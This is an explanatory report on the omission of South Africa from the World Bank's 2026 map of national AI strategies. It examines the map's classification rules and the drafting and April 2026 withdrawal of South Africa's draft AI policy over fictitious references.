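# South Africa's absence from the World Bank's 2026 map of national AI strategies

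## The World Bank report, the map and the omission

On 4 August 2026 the World Bank, an international lender to developing countries, published *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (the Report). A world map in its overview chapter shows which economies had a national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy as of June 2026, and South Africa is not among them.

In a note beneath the map, the World Bank team writes that it left South Africa out "because of the withdrawal of the Draft National AI Policy in April 2026". The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) was a proposal for public comment. The minister responsible withdrew it after it emerged that its reference list included works that do not exist.

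South African technology sites made the same connection as the World Bank on the day the Report came out. McLeod (2026) headlined his article *South Africa's AI policy collapse shows up in World Bank report*, and Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*, called the omission "a direct consequence" of the collapse. It is unclear whether the collapse fully explains the omission, since South Africa withdrew a draft rather than a finished policy.

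### The Report and its argument

The World Development Report is the World Bank's flagship annual publication, in which its staff assemble evidence and advice on one development theme. Gaurav Nayyar directed the 2026 edition under the guidance of Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist. Two academics at South African universities, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand, sat on its academic advisory committee. Under a disclaimer that covers the whole report, including the map, the findings are the work of staff and outside contributors and do not necessarily reflect the views of the Bank, its board or its member governments. The Bank also does not guarantee that the data are complete or current. The note on South Africa is therefore an explanation from the people who made the map, not a formal verdict by the Bank on the country's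 AI policy.

The team argues that developing countries should adopt and adapt AI before they try to advance it. Adopting means using existing tools, adapting means building tools that fit local languages, institutions and ways of working, and advancing means helping to develop the most capable systems. One reason for this order is cost, because a clinic or a school can benefit from a small, cheap model without anyone in the country building a large one. The other is the need to suit local conditions. One medical AI used in Nigeria had learned from rich countries' data, and it suggested more lab tests than made sense there. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor designed for basic phones and weak connections produced nearly a full year of learning for as little as $5 per student. Gill concludes in the foreword that developing economies need strategies built mainly on adaptation, and that most of them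 cannot yet make advancement a large part of the plan. The World Bank (2026) adds in its press release that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries.

The team assigns governments three jobs: to supply the conditions for AI (electricity, connectivity, skills and data), to use it in public services, and to regulate it. The team opens its discussion of these jobs with the map of national strategies, as evidence that countries are already choosing how to do them. More than 80 countries had published a strategy by June 2026.

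### Income groups

The map colours each economy that has a strategy by its income group, a classification the World Bank uses across its statistics. The groups are based on gross national income per person, which is the total income of a country's residents divided by its population, converted to US dollars in a way that smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates. The Bank refers to "economies" because the list includes territories that report their own statistics, such as Hong Kong and Puerto Rico. The map's classification is based on incomes in 2024, and the World Bank set the thresholds as follows.

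| Income group | Income per person, 2024 | Number of economies | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | $1,135 or less | 25 | Rwanda, Uganda, Mozambique |
| Lower-middle | $1,136 to $4,495 | 50 | Kenya, Nigeria, India |
| Upper-middle | $4,496 to $13,935 | 54 | South Africa, Brazil, China |
| High | more than $13,935 | 87 | United States, Chile, Seychelles |

Ethiopia and Venezuela had no group that year. The Bank revises the list every 1 July, so a revision fell between the map's June cut-off and the Report's publication. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that six countries moved up a group in that revision and none moved down. South Africa was not one of the six, so it remains upper-middle income. The groups also inform decisions about which countries can borrow on concessional terms, that is, more cheaply than at market rates.

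In the headline above the map, the team states that very few low-income countries have published a strategy, and Rwanda is the only one of the 25 that has. South Africa's income per person is at least about four times the low-income ceiling, and the country is in the same income group as Brazil and China. A general shortage of strategies among the poorest countries therefore cannot explain its absence from the map. South Africa is also one of only four countries that the team discusses by name in the note.

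### Strategy, policy, draft and law

The map counts strategies, the withdrawn document was a draft policy, and neither is a law. South African officials have trouble keeping such terms apart. The Presidency, which supports the president and coordinates government, consulted departments for its *National Policy Development Framework 2020* (2020), the government's guide to making policy. It found a "pronounced confusion" among them over the differences between green papers, white papers, policies, legislation, frameworks and strategies.

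The Presidency defines a policy as an authoritative statement by policy makers in response to a problem or an opportunity. It contains goals and a course of action for reaching them. Officials learn from it what to work towards and the public learns what to expect, but it does not bind companies or citizens as a statute does. The Presidency states explicitly that a white paper, the traditional form of a final and comprehensive policy position, has no force of law.

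The World Bank team defines a national AI strategy as a stand-alone, government-led framework that sets out a country's vision and action plan for AI. In South African practice, neither a strategy nor a policy ranks above the other. A department may write a strategy to carry out a policy that Cabinet has approved, or a policy to carry out a strategy, and according to the Presidency no rule settles which comes first. This helps explain how South Africa's place on a map of strategies could depend on a document with "policy" in its title. The team evidently regarded that document as the one that might have earned the country a place, so its title does not seem to have been the obstacle.

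A draft for comment (the older term is green paper) is a policy that the government has proposed but not yet settled. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies called its text a "work-in-progress" and a "point of departure", and deliberately left some of the wording open so that industry and specialists could help fill it in. Lawyers quoted in The Citizen's *Government publishes draft AI policy for public comment* told businesses that the draft did not yet create binding obligations, though they saw it as a sign of more regulatory attention to come.

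A bill takes force as an Act once Parliament has passed it and the president has assented and set a starting date. A minister can then issue regulations that fill in the detail. The withdrawal of the draft policy changed no Acts or regulations. South Africa already had statutes that bear on AI, and they still applied after the withdrawal. The draft listed many of them, including the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013, the Cybercrimes Act of 2020 and the Copyright Act of 1978. The country lost a proposal, which included plans for an AI ethics board and an ombudsperson to take up complaints.

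### The path of a South African policy

A national policy usually starts in the department responsible for the subject. Officials research the problem, consult other departments and outside groups, and write a draft. They must also put the draft through the Socio-Economic Impact Assessment System, which estimates its likely costs, benefits and risks. Cabinet adopted the system in 2015 and required it for all policies, bills and regulations.

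The text then goes through clusters, the committees where departments with related work coordinate. Acts Online's *Draft National Policy on Artificial Intelligence Progresses to Economic Cluster* (2026) reports that in February 2026 officials told a parliamentary committee that the AI policy was ready for the economic cluster. After that, it would go to a Cabinet committee and then to Cabinet.

At this point Cabinet approves the publication of a draft for public comment, but does not yet adopt the policy. SAnews' *Draft AI policy approved for publication for public comment* (2026), from the government's news agency, describes the decision correctly in its title. The minister then publishes the draft in the Government Gazette, the official journal for state notices. He published the draft AI policy under section 85(2)(b) of the Constitution, which gives the president and Cabinet the power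 to develop and implement national policy, and allowed sixty days for written submissions.

After the comment period, the department revises the text and takes it back to Cabinet for final approval. The country has a full policy only after that approval. The Presidency treats a public policy as ready to implement once elected policy makers and senior officials have authorised it through the formal process. The government can then produce sector plans and guidelines, and bills where it wants binding rules.

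The route is slow, and the Presidency attributes most of the delay to consultation and approval rather than drafting. The expected date for the AI policy slipped accordingly. The draft's own schedule placed the final version in the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days before the draft appeared in the Gazette. *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (Baker McKenzie, 2026) gave a later target, the 2026/27 financial year, which runs to the end of March 2027. The withdrawal sent the work back to the Department, and a new text must again pass Cabinet before the public can read it. *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the new text will not be public before that month.

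### The four dates

The minister announced the withdrawal in April, and the formal notice followed in June. The World Bank team uses the April date in its note.

- 10 April 2026: the Department publishes the draft policy in the Government Gazette and invites comment.
- 26 April 2026: Solly Malatsi, the Minister of Communications and Digital Technologies, announces that he is withdrawing it. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) he says that the fictitious references have "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy".
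- 12 June 2026: the Gazette carries the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), a notice of two sentences that withdraws the draft "in its entirety". Cabinet had approved the step shortly before, as SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported, to allow the Department to rework the text.
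- 4 August 2026: the World Bank publishes the Report, with the map and its note on South Africa.

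## How the map sorts countries

The World Bank team sorts economies into three groups: those with a national AI strategy, those with a "national strategy in preparation" and those with "no strategy in place". It colours the first group by income, with an extra colour for economies that have no income group, and gives each of the other two groups a single colour. A country's colour therefore depends first on whether the team accepted one of its documents as a national AI strategy. The team explains its choices in a source line and a seven-sentence note beneath the map.

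### The test for a strategy

The team required a stand-alone, government-led framework with a vision and an action plan, whose full text could be found online as of June 2026. It gives no examples of documents that failed, but on a plain reading each requirement rules some out.

| Part of the test | What it would exclude |
| --- | --- |
| Stand-alone | A chapter on AI inside a wider digital or innovation plan |
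| Government-led | A roadmap from a university, a company or an industry association |
| The country's vision | A plan for one city, one province or one ministry |
| Action plan | A statement of ethical principles with no steps attached |
| Full text online | A strategy known only from a speech or a press release |

The online condition makes the sorting easier to verify, because anyone who doubts a country's classification can look for the document. It also stops a government from getting onto the map by announcing a strategy that nobody outside the government can read.

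The second group, strategies in preparation, is broad. The team includes everything "from early stages of consultation to near-final drafts", so a government that has held one workshop gets the same colour as one that needs only a final signature. A near-final draft belongs in this group even if it has a vision, an action plan and a government author, and even if the government has posted the whole text for public comment. "Published" must therefore mean that the document is finished and that the government has issued it as its strategy. The team does not specify which act finishes a strategy. It could be a cabinet decision, a minister's signature or a public launch, depending on the country.

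*State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) reviewed twenty African countries and reported that over half had "published or drafted" a national strategy. The World Bank team would put countries with published strategies in one group and those with drafts in another.

The third group has no definition of its own. It contains the economies left over once the team has filled the other two.

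### The cut-off and the income list

The map's cut-off is June 2026, so a strategy issued in July does not count, even though the Report came out in August. The cut-off is also why the team coloured the map by the income groups from before the 1 July revision.

*Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues the data and code behind the Report's charts and maps, shows that chapters 1 and 6 use the newer list of 1 July 2026. A country that moved up a group that day can appear in its old group on the map and in its new one a few chapters later. The difference affects only the colour on the map of a country that already has a strategy.

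### Where the list of strategies comes from

The team describes the map as its own work, based on *The Global Landscape of National AI Strategies*, a paper by Roxana Radu, an associate professor at the University of Oxford. It is one of nineteen background papers that the World Bank lists for the Report.

*Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026), the abstract of a paper for a political science conference in September 2026, describes how Radu built a dataset of strategies. The conference paper and the background paper have different titles but are probably the same study, or at least share the dataset. A notice from her department, *The Global Landscape of National AI Strategies* (Blavatnik School of Government, 2026), describes the background paper in almost exactly the words that open the abstract.

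Radu combined data she had gathered herself with two existing lists: the 2024 version of Our World in Data's list and the 2025 AI dashboard of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). From these sources she counts more than 80 countries that released official AI strategies between 2017 and mid-2025. The dataset she analyses covers a slightly shorter period, from January 2018 to June 2025. She does not explain the difference, but the 2017 strategies may have entered the count through the two outside lists. She also does not explain in the abstract how she searched for strategies or what she did when the lists disagreed about a country.

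Combining lists in this way requires a good deal of selection. *Strategising AI at the National Level*, an article from Singapore's Civil Service College, was written when more than 60 countries had launched strategies, and it puts the OECD's collection at over 1,000 AI policy initiatives. Most of those initiatives cannot have been national strategies, so anyone who uses the collection has to pick the strategies out. A definition like the one beneath the map helps with this. It also corrects for the looser or stricter rules that other compilers may have used, but only if someone applied it afresh to every entry.

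The abstract does not show that anyone did. Radu's main purpose was to compare what strategies contain. She chose 25 countries from different regions and income levels and read their strategies closely under eight headings:

- use of AI in the public sector
- ethics and responsible development
- regulation
- environmental sustainability
- international cooperation
- public investment and funding
- the business environment
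- the workforce and its skills

Those 25 countries are fewer than a third of the total. The reading would have shown whether any of their documents was really a set of principles or a chapter of another document. It is unclear how closely Radu or the World Bank team examined the remaining countries' documents.

People probably sorted the countries, rather than an AI model. The World Bank team says it used several models to code and label unstructured data for the Report. In the note to a chart of government purchasing, for example, it names GPT-5 as the model that classified about 6.1 million contracts, but it names no model beneath the map.

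### The missing year

Radu's dataset ends in June 2025 and the map's cut-off is June 2026, yet both totals are "more than 80". Either somebody updated the dataset or the map's data was a year old for most countries.

The dataset ended about ten months before South Africa published and withdrew its draft, so somebody must have revisited at least part of it to decide on South Africa. The condition that the full text could be found online is also dated June 2026. That suggests a new search for documents, although it may only mean that somebody checked that the old links still worked.

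The unchanged total is weak evidence of neglect, because "more than 80" could mean 81 or 89, and the online condition may have removed some countries while new strategies added others. Radu's abstract for a September 2026 conference is perhaps stronger evidence, since it still gives June 2025 as the end of her data. But academics usually submit abstracts months before they speak, and the World Bank team could have extended the list without her.

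It is unclear whether anyone checked every country for strategies issued between July 2025 and June 2026. If nobody did, some countries that published a strategy in that year are in the wrong group, and South Africa's assessment is more current than theirs.

A list of countries, with the title and date of the document behind each one, would settle most questions about how the map sorts them. Nayyar and colleagues describe more than fifty datasets in their catalogue entry, but none is for this map. The only data file they place in the overview chapter's folder is an anonymised survey of government agencies. They do list a file for the Report's other map, which shows where data centres are, and a dataset on which governments have a dedicated AI agency, a question much like the one about strategies. For the agency dataset, the team searched government websites across 218 countries and territories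 and recorded the links it relied on. The package may contain an uncatalogued file on strategies. If not, readers can see a country's colour but not the document it is based on.

### The four countries in the note

The four countries that the team names in its note raise different problems.

Ethiopia has a strategy that meets the test, but the team coloured the country "unclassified" because it had no income group. Its strategy therefore does not count towards the low-income total. Onunwa and Shehu scored twenty countries on the design and delivery of their AI policies and gave Ethiopia and Egypt the highest marks.

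Lebanon and Switzerland are exceptions to the definition. For both, the team counts "published sector-based strategies", which cover AI in particular fields. Such a strategy may be a stand-alone, government-led document with a detailed plan of action, but it does not normally set out a vision for the whole country. The team does not name the documents or explain why it accepted them.

There is a reasonable case for accepting sector plans. A government that has planned for AI in several important sectors may be better prepared than one with a single national document, and showing it as having no strategy would mislead. *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (2026), a study from the Arab Monetary Fund, also includes Lebanon among eleven Arab countries whose national strategies it covers.

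The team gives no general rule for this exception. It does not state how many sectors are enough, or whether it looked for sector strategies in every country that lacked a national one. If it did not, another country with similar documents could be in the third group only because nobody raised its case. The team does name the two countries the exception covers, so a reader who prefers the strict definition can take them off the list.

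South Africa is the only one of the four that the team leaves out of the first group. The team cites the draft's withdrawal rather than a failure to meet any part of the definition, although a draft would ordinarily belong with strategies in preparation. It writes that South Africa is "not included as an economy with a strategy", which rules out the first group but doesn't explain the choice between the other two. A government that is rewriting a withdrawn draft could plausibly count as having a strategy under development.

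### Expired strategies and missing texts

The team does not say how it treats strategies that have expired. Many plans cover a fixed period, and a document from early 2018, when Radu's dataset begins, would have been more than eight years old at the cut-off. It would still pass every part of the stated test if its text were still online.

Whether a lapsed strategy should count depends on what the map is meant to record. The headline and accompanying text refer to countries that "have published" or "had published" strategies, which would include a country whose strategy has since lapsed. The legend, however, refers to economies "with" strategies, and its third category is "no strategy in place", which suggests that the first group has a strategy in place now. On that reading, a plan that ended years ago, with no successor, should not count.

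The team cited a withdrawal as grounds for leaving South Africa out, so a published strategy did not count permanently in every case. A withdrawal is a deliberate public act with a date, but a strategy can lapse without any announcement, and officials may keep using it after its final year. To exclude expired strategies, the team would have had to decide whether each country's old plan still guided policy, which is much harder than finding a document.

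The map can also misclassify a country if the full text of its strategy is not online. If a government adopts a strategy but releases only a summary, or its website is down when the team searches, the team cannot put the country in the first group. Both other labels would be wrong, because the strategy is neither in preparation nor absent. A country may therefore be labelled "No strategy in place" only because the team found no full text. This probably happens more often to governments with little money for websites and archives, so the map may slightly understate how many poorer countries have a strategy.

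## What the inventory shows across countries

More than 80 countries have published a strategy. If the total is below 90, they make up 37 to 41 percent of the 218 economies in the World Bank's statistics. Most economies, like South Africa, therefore have no published strategy, although some of these are small territories with little reason to write one.

The total has risen quickly. Radu counted just over 60 countries with national AI strategies in an earlier conference abstract, *The second generation of national AI strategies*. Eight of them had issued updated strategies or action plans, and many other governments were working on their first. About twenty more countries have published a strategy since.

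The World Bank team found that more than half of high-income countries have a national AI strategy, while Rwanda is the only low-income country with one. KT Press, a Rwandan news site, presented the finding as putting Rwanda ahead of its low-income peers.

### The middle-income groups

That comparison leaves out the 104 middle-income economies, including South Africa, but the team's other figures limit how many of them can have a strategy. If more than half of the 87 high-income economies have one, at least 44 do. Rwanda and Ethiopia are two more. The total is at most 89, so no more than 43 middle-income economies, or 41 percent, can have a strategy.

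This ceiling assumes that the team measured "more than half" against all 87 high-income economies, but the team writes of "countries" and may have left out territories such as Hong Kong and Puerto Rico. If it counted only 60 high-income countries, for example, "more than half" would mean at least 31, and the ceiling for middle-income economies would rise to 56, or 54 percent.

Even on the second assumption, at least 48 middle-income economies had no published strategy. South Africa's absence stands out next to Brazil or China but is not unusual for a middle-income country. The calculation combines upper-middle-income and lower-middle-income economies, so it is unclear how South Africa compares with other upper-middle-income economies.

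### The low-income share and Ethiopia

One of the 25 low-income countries, or 4 percent, has a national AI strategy. Counting Ethiopia, which has a strategy but is not assigned an income group, as low income would raise the share to two of 26, or 7.7 percent.

The share of low-income countries with a strategy would nearly double, but only because the group is so small that each country is worth about four percentage points. Rwanda would no longer be the only low-income country with a strategy, but the map's headline, that very few low-income countries have published one, would still hold. The gap between low-income and high-income countries would shrink from at least 46 points to at least 42. The worldwide total would not change, because the map already shows Ethiopia as having a strategy.

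Malawi is a similar case. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures*, a repost of a May 2026 article from the London School of Economics' business blog, includes a Malawian document in its comparison of national strategies. Malawi is a low-income country, so the World Bank team must have missed this document, judged it unfinished or found that it failed some other part of the test. Adding both Malawi and Ethiopia would bring the low-income figure to three out of 26, or about 12 percent. At least ten more of these countries would still need a strategy for the group to reach half.

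### What the strategies contain

The count gives every strategy equal weight, whatever its contents. Radu's close reading of 25 strategies gives a better idea of what they contain, although her abstract doesn't name the countries or explain how she chose them. She describes her findings with words such as "most" and "a few" rather than numbers. Her evidence on the poorest countries must be limited, since by the World Bank team's test only Rwanda and perhaps Ethiopia had a strategy for her to read.

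The strategies most consistently emphasise research capacity and computing infrastructure, which governments generally plan to fund through partnerships with private companies. This partly conflicts with the World Bank team's advice that developing countries should adopt and adapt AI before trying to advance it, though local firms also need computing power to adapt existing models. The team warns that building every layer of the AI industry at home is extremely costly, and suggests combining openly available models with computing centres that several countries share.

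Support for businesses that might use AI varies much more. Some governments plan subsidies, tax credits for small firms and start-ups, or rules that require public bodies to buy AI products. Radu finds that others only acknowledge that such measures exist. In the World Bank team's surveys of firms in developing countries, the two main reasons for not using AI were cost and lack of knowledge about it, so money would solve only part of the problem.

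Governments also differ on standards, the technical rules for matters such as testing, auditing and managing risk. More than 800 AI standards exist or are under development. A minority of the governments in Radu's sample want to lead in setting standards or to bring hardware production home. Most defer to existing international standards. That saves effort, but the World Bank team notes that developing countries often have little influence over how international bodies write those standards.

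Radu finds that the strategies are least consistent on the environment. A few have a section on "green AI", but the large majority promote the use of AI without accounting for its ecological effects. This omission matters more as computing grows, and the World Bank team cites a projection that data centres will use twice as much electricity by 2030.

On regulation, she concludes that a "pro-innovation paradigm" still dominates. Governments mainly see their job as helping an AI industry grow and bringing AI into public services, and they combine several forms of oversight. The article that Spill reposted distinguishes how a government wants to control AI from what it wants AI to achieve. Two governments can agree on one and differ on the other, so sorting every country into an American, European or Chinese camp works poorly.

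### Rwanda, Singapore and Hungary

The World Bank team counts Rwanda's *The National AI Policy* as a strategy, which supports the view that the word "policy" in the title of South Africa's draft did not keep the country off the map. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* describes Rwanda as an early mover, with a strategy dated 2022, on a continent where work on AI policy has accelerated since 2020.

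The OECD summarises the Rwandan document in its online database of AI policies. The government's vision is for Rwanda to become a global centre for AI research and innovation. It sets five objectives:

- to make Rwanda "Africa's AI Lab" and a champion of responsible AI
- to build modern skills and an understanding of AI among the population
- to create an open, secure and trusted supply of data
- to change the public sector so that it can use AI
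- to speed up responsible use of AI in private companies

In the World Bank team's terms, the vision is about advancing AI, but four of the five objectives are mainly about using it. That is close to the order the team recommends. The team reports that Rwanda is introducing lessons on AI in secondary schools as part of its wider digital plans. Rwanda is also one of six countries in a study of regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies test AI products while regulators learn how they work.

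Singapore is much richer and has already published a second strategy. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), a comparison by the Dutch research institute Clingendael, breaks Singapore's approach into three systems, ten enablers and 15 actions. Singapore already has the institutions to carry it out. A digital ministry sets the direction, a statutory board under it leads on AI governance, and the existing regulators for finance, competition and personal data apply the principles in their own fields. There is also a separate institute for AI safety.

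Hungary's case shows how hard it is to judge a strategy from its text alone. In *Hungary and AI*, Ferenczy (2025) assessed whether 22 goals from the national strategy were clear, who was responsible for them, when they were due and how the government would pay for them. To do this, he used financial records and interviews with senior figures in Hungarian AI policy as well as the strategy itself. He estimated the AI-related public money at €4.65 billion. The World Bank's map does not show whether a strategy has funding on this scale or none.

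### Dedicated AI agencies

A government also needs a body to carry out its plans, such as a national AI office or a safety institute. The World Bank team charts shares for 176 countries from its dataset on dedicated AI agencies, and the number of agencies can be estimated from those shares.

| Income group | Countries in the sample | Share with an AI agency | Implied number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
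| Low | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Lower-middle | 38 | 29% | 11 |
| Upper-middle | 49 | 24% | 12 |
| High | 69 | 39% | 27 |

The text gives the low-income share as 9 percent rather than 10, a minor difference. Two agencies among 20 countries is exactly 10 percent, while two among 22 would be about 9 percent, so the text may be based on an earlier version of the data.

The gap between rich and poor countries is smaller for AI agencies than for AI strategies. High-income countries are about four times as likely as low-income ones to have an agency, but more than twelve times as likely to have a strategy. Lower-middle-income countries are slightly more likely than upper-middle-income ones to have an agency, but the groups are so small that three more agencies in the upper-middle group would reverse the order.

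Most high-income countries have no dedicated agency either, and lacking one is not necessarily a weakness. New agencies are expensive, and the team warns that a government may set one up to look active without giving it the resources to do its work. Egypt mostly adds AI to the duties of its existing regulators, which the team considers a practical choice for a country whose institutions are still developing.

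### Whether the countries with most to gain are least prepared

The World Bank team uses the low-income figure to suggest that "countries with the most to gain from AI might be the least prepared". The claims about potential gains and preparedness both need some qualification.

The team's own projections put the larger gains in rich countries. In the most optimistic scenario it cites for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing countries, an increase one-third as large. The claim that poor countries have the most to gain must therefore rest on need, because AI could help most where doctors, teachers and other skilled workers are scarce. That is plausible, but it describes what poor countries could gain under better conditions. The team attributes about two-thirds of the gap in expected productivity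 gains to wider use of AI in advanced economies.

Lacking an AI strategy is also an imperfect sign that a country is unprepared. Between May 2024 and December 2025, Israel's state audit office led a joint audit with eleven other national audit offices, all European. The auditors found that some governments had approved AI strategies, while others relied on broader digital strategies, separate initiatives or drafts. Few people would call all the governments without an approved AI strategy unprepared. Bangladesh's national AI policy was still a draft when the World Bank team wrote the Report, but its agriculture and health ministries were already using AI, and the country had spent more than a decade moving public services online.

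Still, the difference between 4 percent and more than half is too large to come only from differences in definition. There are at least three possible explanations.

One factor is income. Governments have more reason to write an AI strategy when they have an AI industry to promote. According to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), high-income countries have 17 percent of the world's people but produce 87 percent of notable AI models and receive 91 percent of venture capital. They also host 77 percent of the data-centre capacity that operators rent to other companies. A low-income country's government has far less to plan for, and may reasonably work on electricity and schools first.

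Income alone does not determine whether a country has a strategy. Rwanda is poor and has one, while nearly half of high-income countries may not. A World Bank blog post on AI readiness, drawing on an International Monetary Fund index, reports that some countries do better than their economic structure would predict. It groups Rwanda with Singapore as an example of strong direction from central government. Making AI a political priority can evidently compensate for some lack of money.

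Administrative capacity probably explains more. A strategy takes officials who understand the subject, time to consult other departments, and leaders who will see it through to approval. The World Bank team surveyed governments on a simpler document, guidelines for civil servants who use generative AI. Only 17 percent of low- and lower-middle-income economies had formal guidelines, compared with 54 percent of richer ones. Another 48 percent of the poorer group were still drafting theirs, compared with 33 percent of the richer group. Including drafts narrows the gap from 37 points to 22.

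If national strategies follow the same pattern, many poorer governments have started work on them but are slow to finish. The number of low-income countries preparing a strategy would be a good test of this, but the team does not give it alongside the figure for published strategies. The survey is also small, covering 57 economies, of which only 12 are low income.

Money and capacity are hard to tell apart, since governments with larger budgets can hire more officials. In low-income countries, 43 percent of data protection authorities strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. But a determined government can create a council or write a strategy years before it has the staff to carry out the work. Egypt set up a national AI council in 2019, but its data protection centre began operating only in late 2025.

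Donor support could narrow the gap or widen it. It can help a government produce a strategy that it could not have written alone, and *Building blocks for national AI strategy and implementation*, by the consultancy BCG and Japan's aid agency JICA, describes this kind of help. But donors may also favour governments that are already interested in AI. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) completed 26 national AI assessments between 2024 and 2026 and had ten more under way, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). UNDP chose the countries partly in response to government requests, so a ministry with no one working on AI was less likely to get an assessment.

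An assessment also falls well short of a published strategy. Some of the recent ones may lead to strategies in a year or two, in which case the map shows low-income countries at an early stage. Testing this would require a list of which governments received help, when, and whether they later published a strategy. The map covers a single date, so it cannot show whether donor support is narrowing the gap.

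None of the three explanations fits South Africa well. It is an upper-middle-income country, and its government had the capacity to write a full draft policy, take it through Cabinet and publish it.

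## How South Africa's draft policy was made and withdrawn

The draft took about two years to produce. According to Acts Online's *Withdrawal of Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the process included a national AI summit in April 2024. That August, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (the Department) issued the South Africa National AI Policy Framework. At least one journal article, *Call for comments on and withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, dates the framework to October 2024, but the Department dates it to August.

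The framework, a first statement of principles, drew 32 submissions. The Department names 28 of the contributors in the draft's reference list. They include Microsoft, Huawei, the state electricity company Eskom, the City of Cape Town, associations of banks and insurers, and the Information Regulator, which enforces data protection law. Officials also consulted other departments, and a working group looked at AI's effects on health, education, finance, agriculture and public safety.

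The draft went further than the framework by adding an ethics board, an ombudsperson, plans for supercomputing centres and a principle the Department calls intergenerational equity, which means that AI policy should serve future generations as well as the present one.

In his Gazette notice, the minister, Solly Malatsi, gives two dates for Cabinet's approval: 25 March 2026 and a special sitting on 1 April. He does not explain why there are two, but Cabinet probably considered the matter at both meetings. Malatsi signed the notice on 9 April, and the Gazette published it the next day. The public had until 4 p.m. on 10 June to comment.

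### What the Department proposed

The draft is 86 pages long. Its stated vision is AI for "inclusive economic growth, job creation, cost reduction, and a developing Africa", and it prioritises education, healthcare and agriculture. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that the draft also aimed to make the country a continental leader in AI innovation. The Department wanted to settle common principles first and then have working groups write a strategy for each sector, rather than regulate every use of AI in one document.

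It arranged its plans under six pillars.

| Pillar | Examples of planned measures |
| --- | --- |
| Capacity and talent development | AI lessons from primary school to university, retraining for workers, national supercomputing facilities |
| AI for inclusive growth and job creation | Start-up accelerators, tax breaks, an AI innovation fund, supervised trials of new products |
| Responsible governance | Cybersecurity rules, stronger data protection, a code of conduct for AI professionals |
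| Ethical and inclusive AI | Tests for bias, independent certification of high-risk systems, African datasets |
| Cultural preservation and international integration | Translation between the 12 official languages, digital archives of indigenous art and music, research with other African countries |
| Human-centred deployment | Human oversight of critical decisions, explanations for people affected by them, pilot projects in public services |

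The Department also planned seven new bodies:

- a National AI Commission, or Office, to coordinate policy and monitor progress
- an AI Ethics Board, to deal with bias, privacy and fairness
- an AI Regulatory Authority, to audit systems, check compliance and issue certificates
- an AI Ombudsperson, to hear challenges from people affected by automated decisions
- an AI Insurance Superfund, to compensate people for harm when it is hard to establish who is liable
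- a National AI Safety Institute, to develop safety guidelines with similar institutes abroad
- an AI-powered monitoring centre, to track how efficiently public services work

Existing regulators would have kept responsibility for their own fields. The communications regulator, for example, would have overseen AI in telecoms and broadcasting, and the Competition Commission would have dealt with fairness in digital markets. The Department would have coordinated a new forum to bring the regulators together.

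Much of the institutional design was unfinished. The Department had not decided whether the commission and the ethics board would be public entities or more independent non-profit companies with some public funding. It also suggested that the commission could house some of the other bodies, so the seven might not all have been separate organisations.

### Risk-based regulation and the three-year plan

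The Department chose a risk-based approach, under which AI systems that could do more harm face stricter requirements. It drew partly on the European Union's AI Act, which takes the same approach and bans some uses of AI. The draft's timetable refers to unacceptable, high, medium and low risks. Elsewhere, the draft's examples of high-risk uses include credit scoring, law enforcement, healthcare and the control of water systems and energy grids.

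An organisation using a high-risk system would have had to explain its outputs, test it for bias and submit it to audits. The organisation would also have had to name an official or entity accountable for the results and tell people in plain language when an automated decision affected them. The Department wanted stricter transparency standards for the public sector than for private companies.

But the draft contains no test for deciding a system's category. A company could have guessed that its credit-scoring model was high risk, but it could not have worked out the category of a tool for sorting job applications or setting insurance premiums. The Department also left open whether high-risk applications would need a licence and whether Parliament would have to pass new legislation. *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper,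 lists other unanswered questions, such as what counts as a "sufficient" explanation, how a developer and its customer would share responsibility, and what the penalties would be.

The plan for carrying out the policy covered three financial years.

| Year | Planned steps |
| --- | --- |
| 2025/26 | Finalise the policy, publish draft rules against unacceptable risks, start work on guidelines |
| 2026/27 | Publish the guidelines, apply the main rules for high-risk uses, draft rules for medium and low risks, adopt sector strategies, begin designing the new bodies and secure funding for them |
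| 2027/28 | Carry out everything else |

The first year of the schedule was already over when the draft appeared. Another law firm, Fasken, therefore expected sector strategies only from 2027/28, a year later than planned (*South Africa publishes draft national artificial intelligence policy for public comment*, 2026).

The order of the steps was a problem even without the delay. The government would have applied rules to high-risk systems in the same year that it began designing and funding the bodies meant to enforce them. Existing regulators would probably have had to do the work in the meantime, or the rules would have gone largely unenforced.

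### How the fictitious references came to light

Article One, an organisation that promotes public participation in government, warned the minister before the story became public. Its director, McCrindle, writes in *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight* that he had asked for a longer comment period and then heard that somebody had found a fictitious journal in the reference list. He checked the references himself and identified six sources that seemed to be fabricated. When the minister's office would not commit to an extension, he wrote again and reported his findings. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, citing the technology site MyBroadband, dates Article One's letter about problems with the draft to 24 April.

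The next day, the news site News24 published its own investigation, *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). Its reporters went through all 67 references, searched for the works and contacted journal editors. They named five cited articles that they could not find anywhere.

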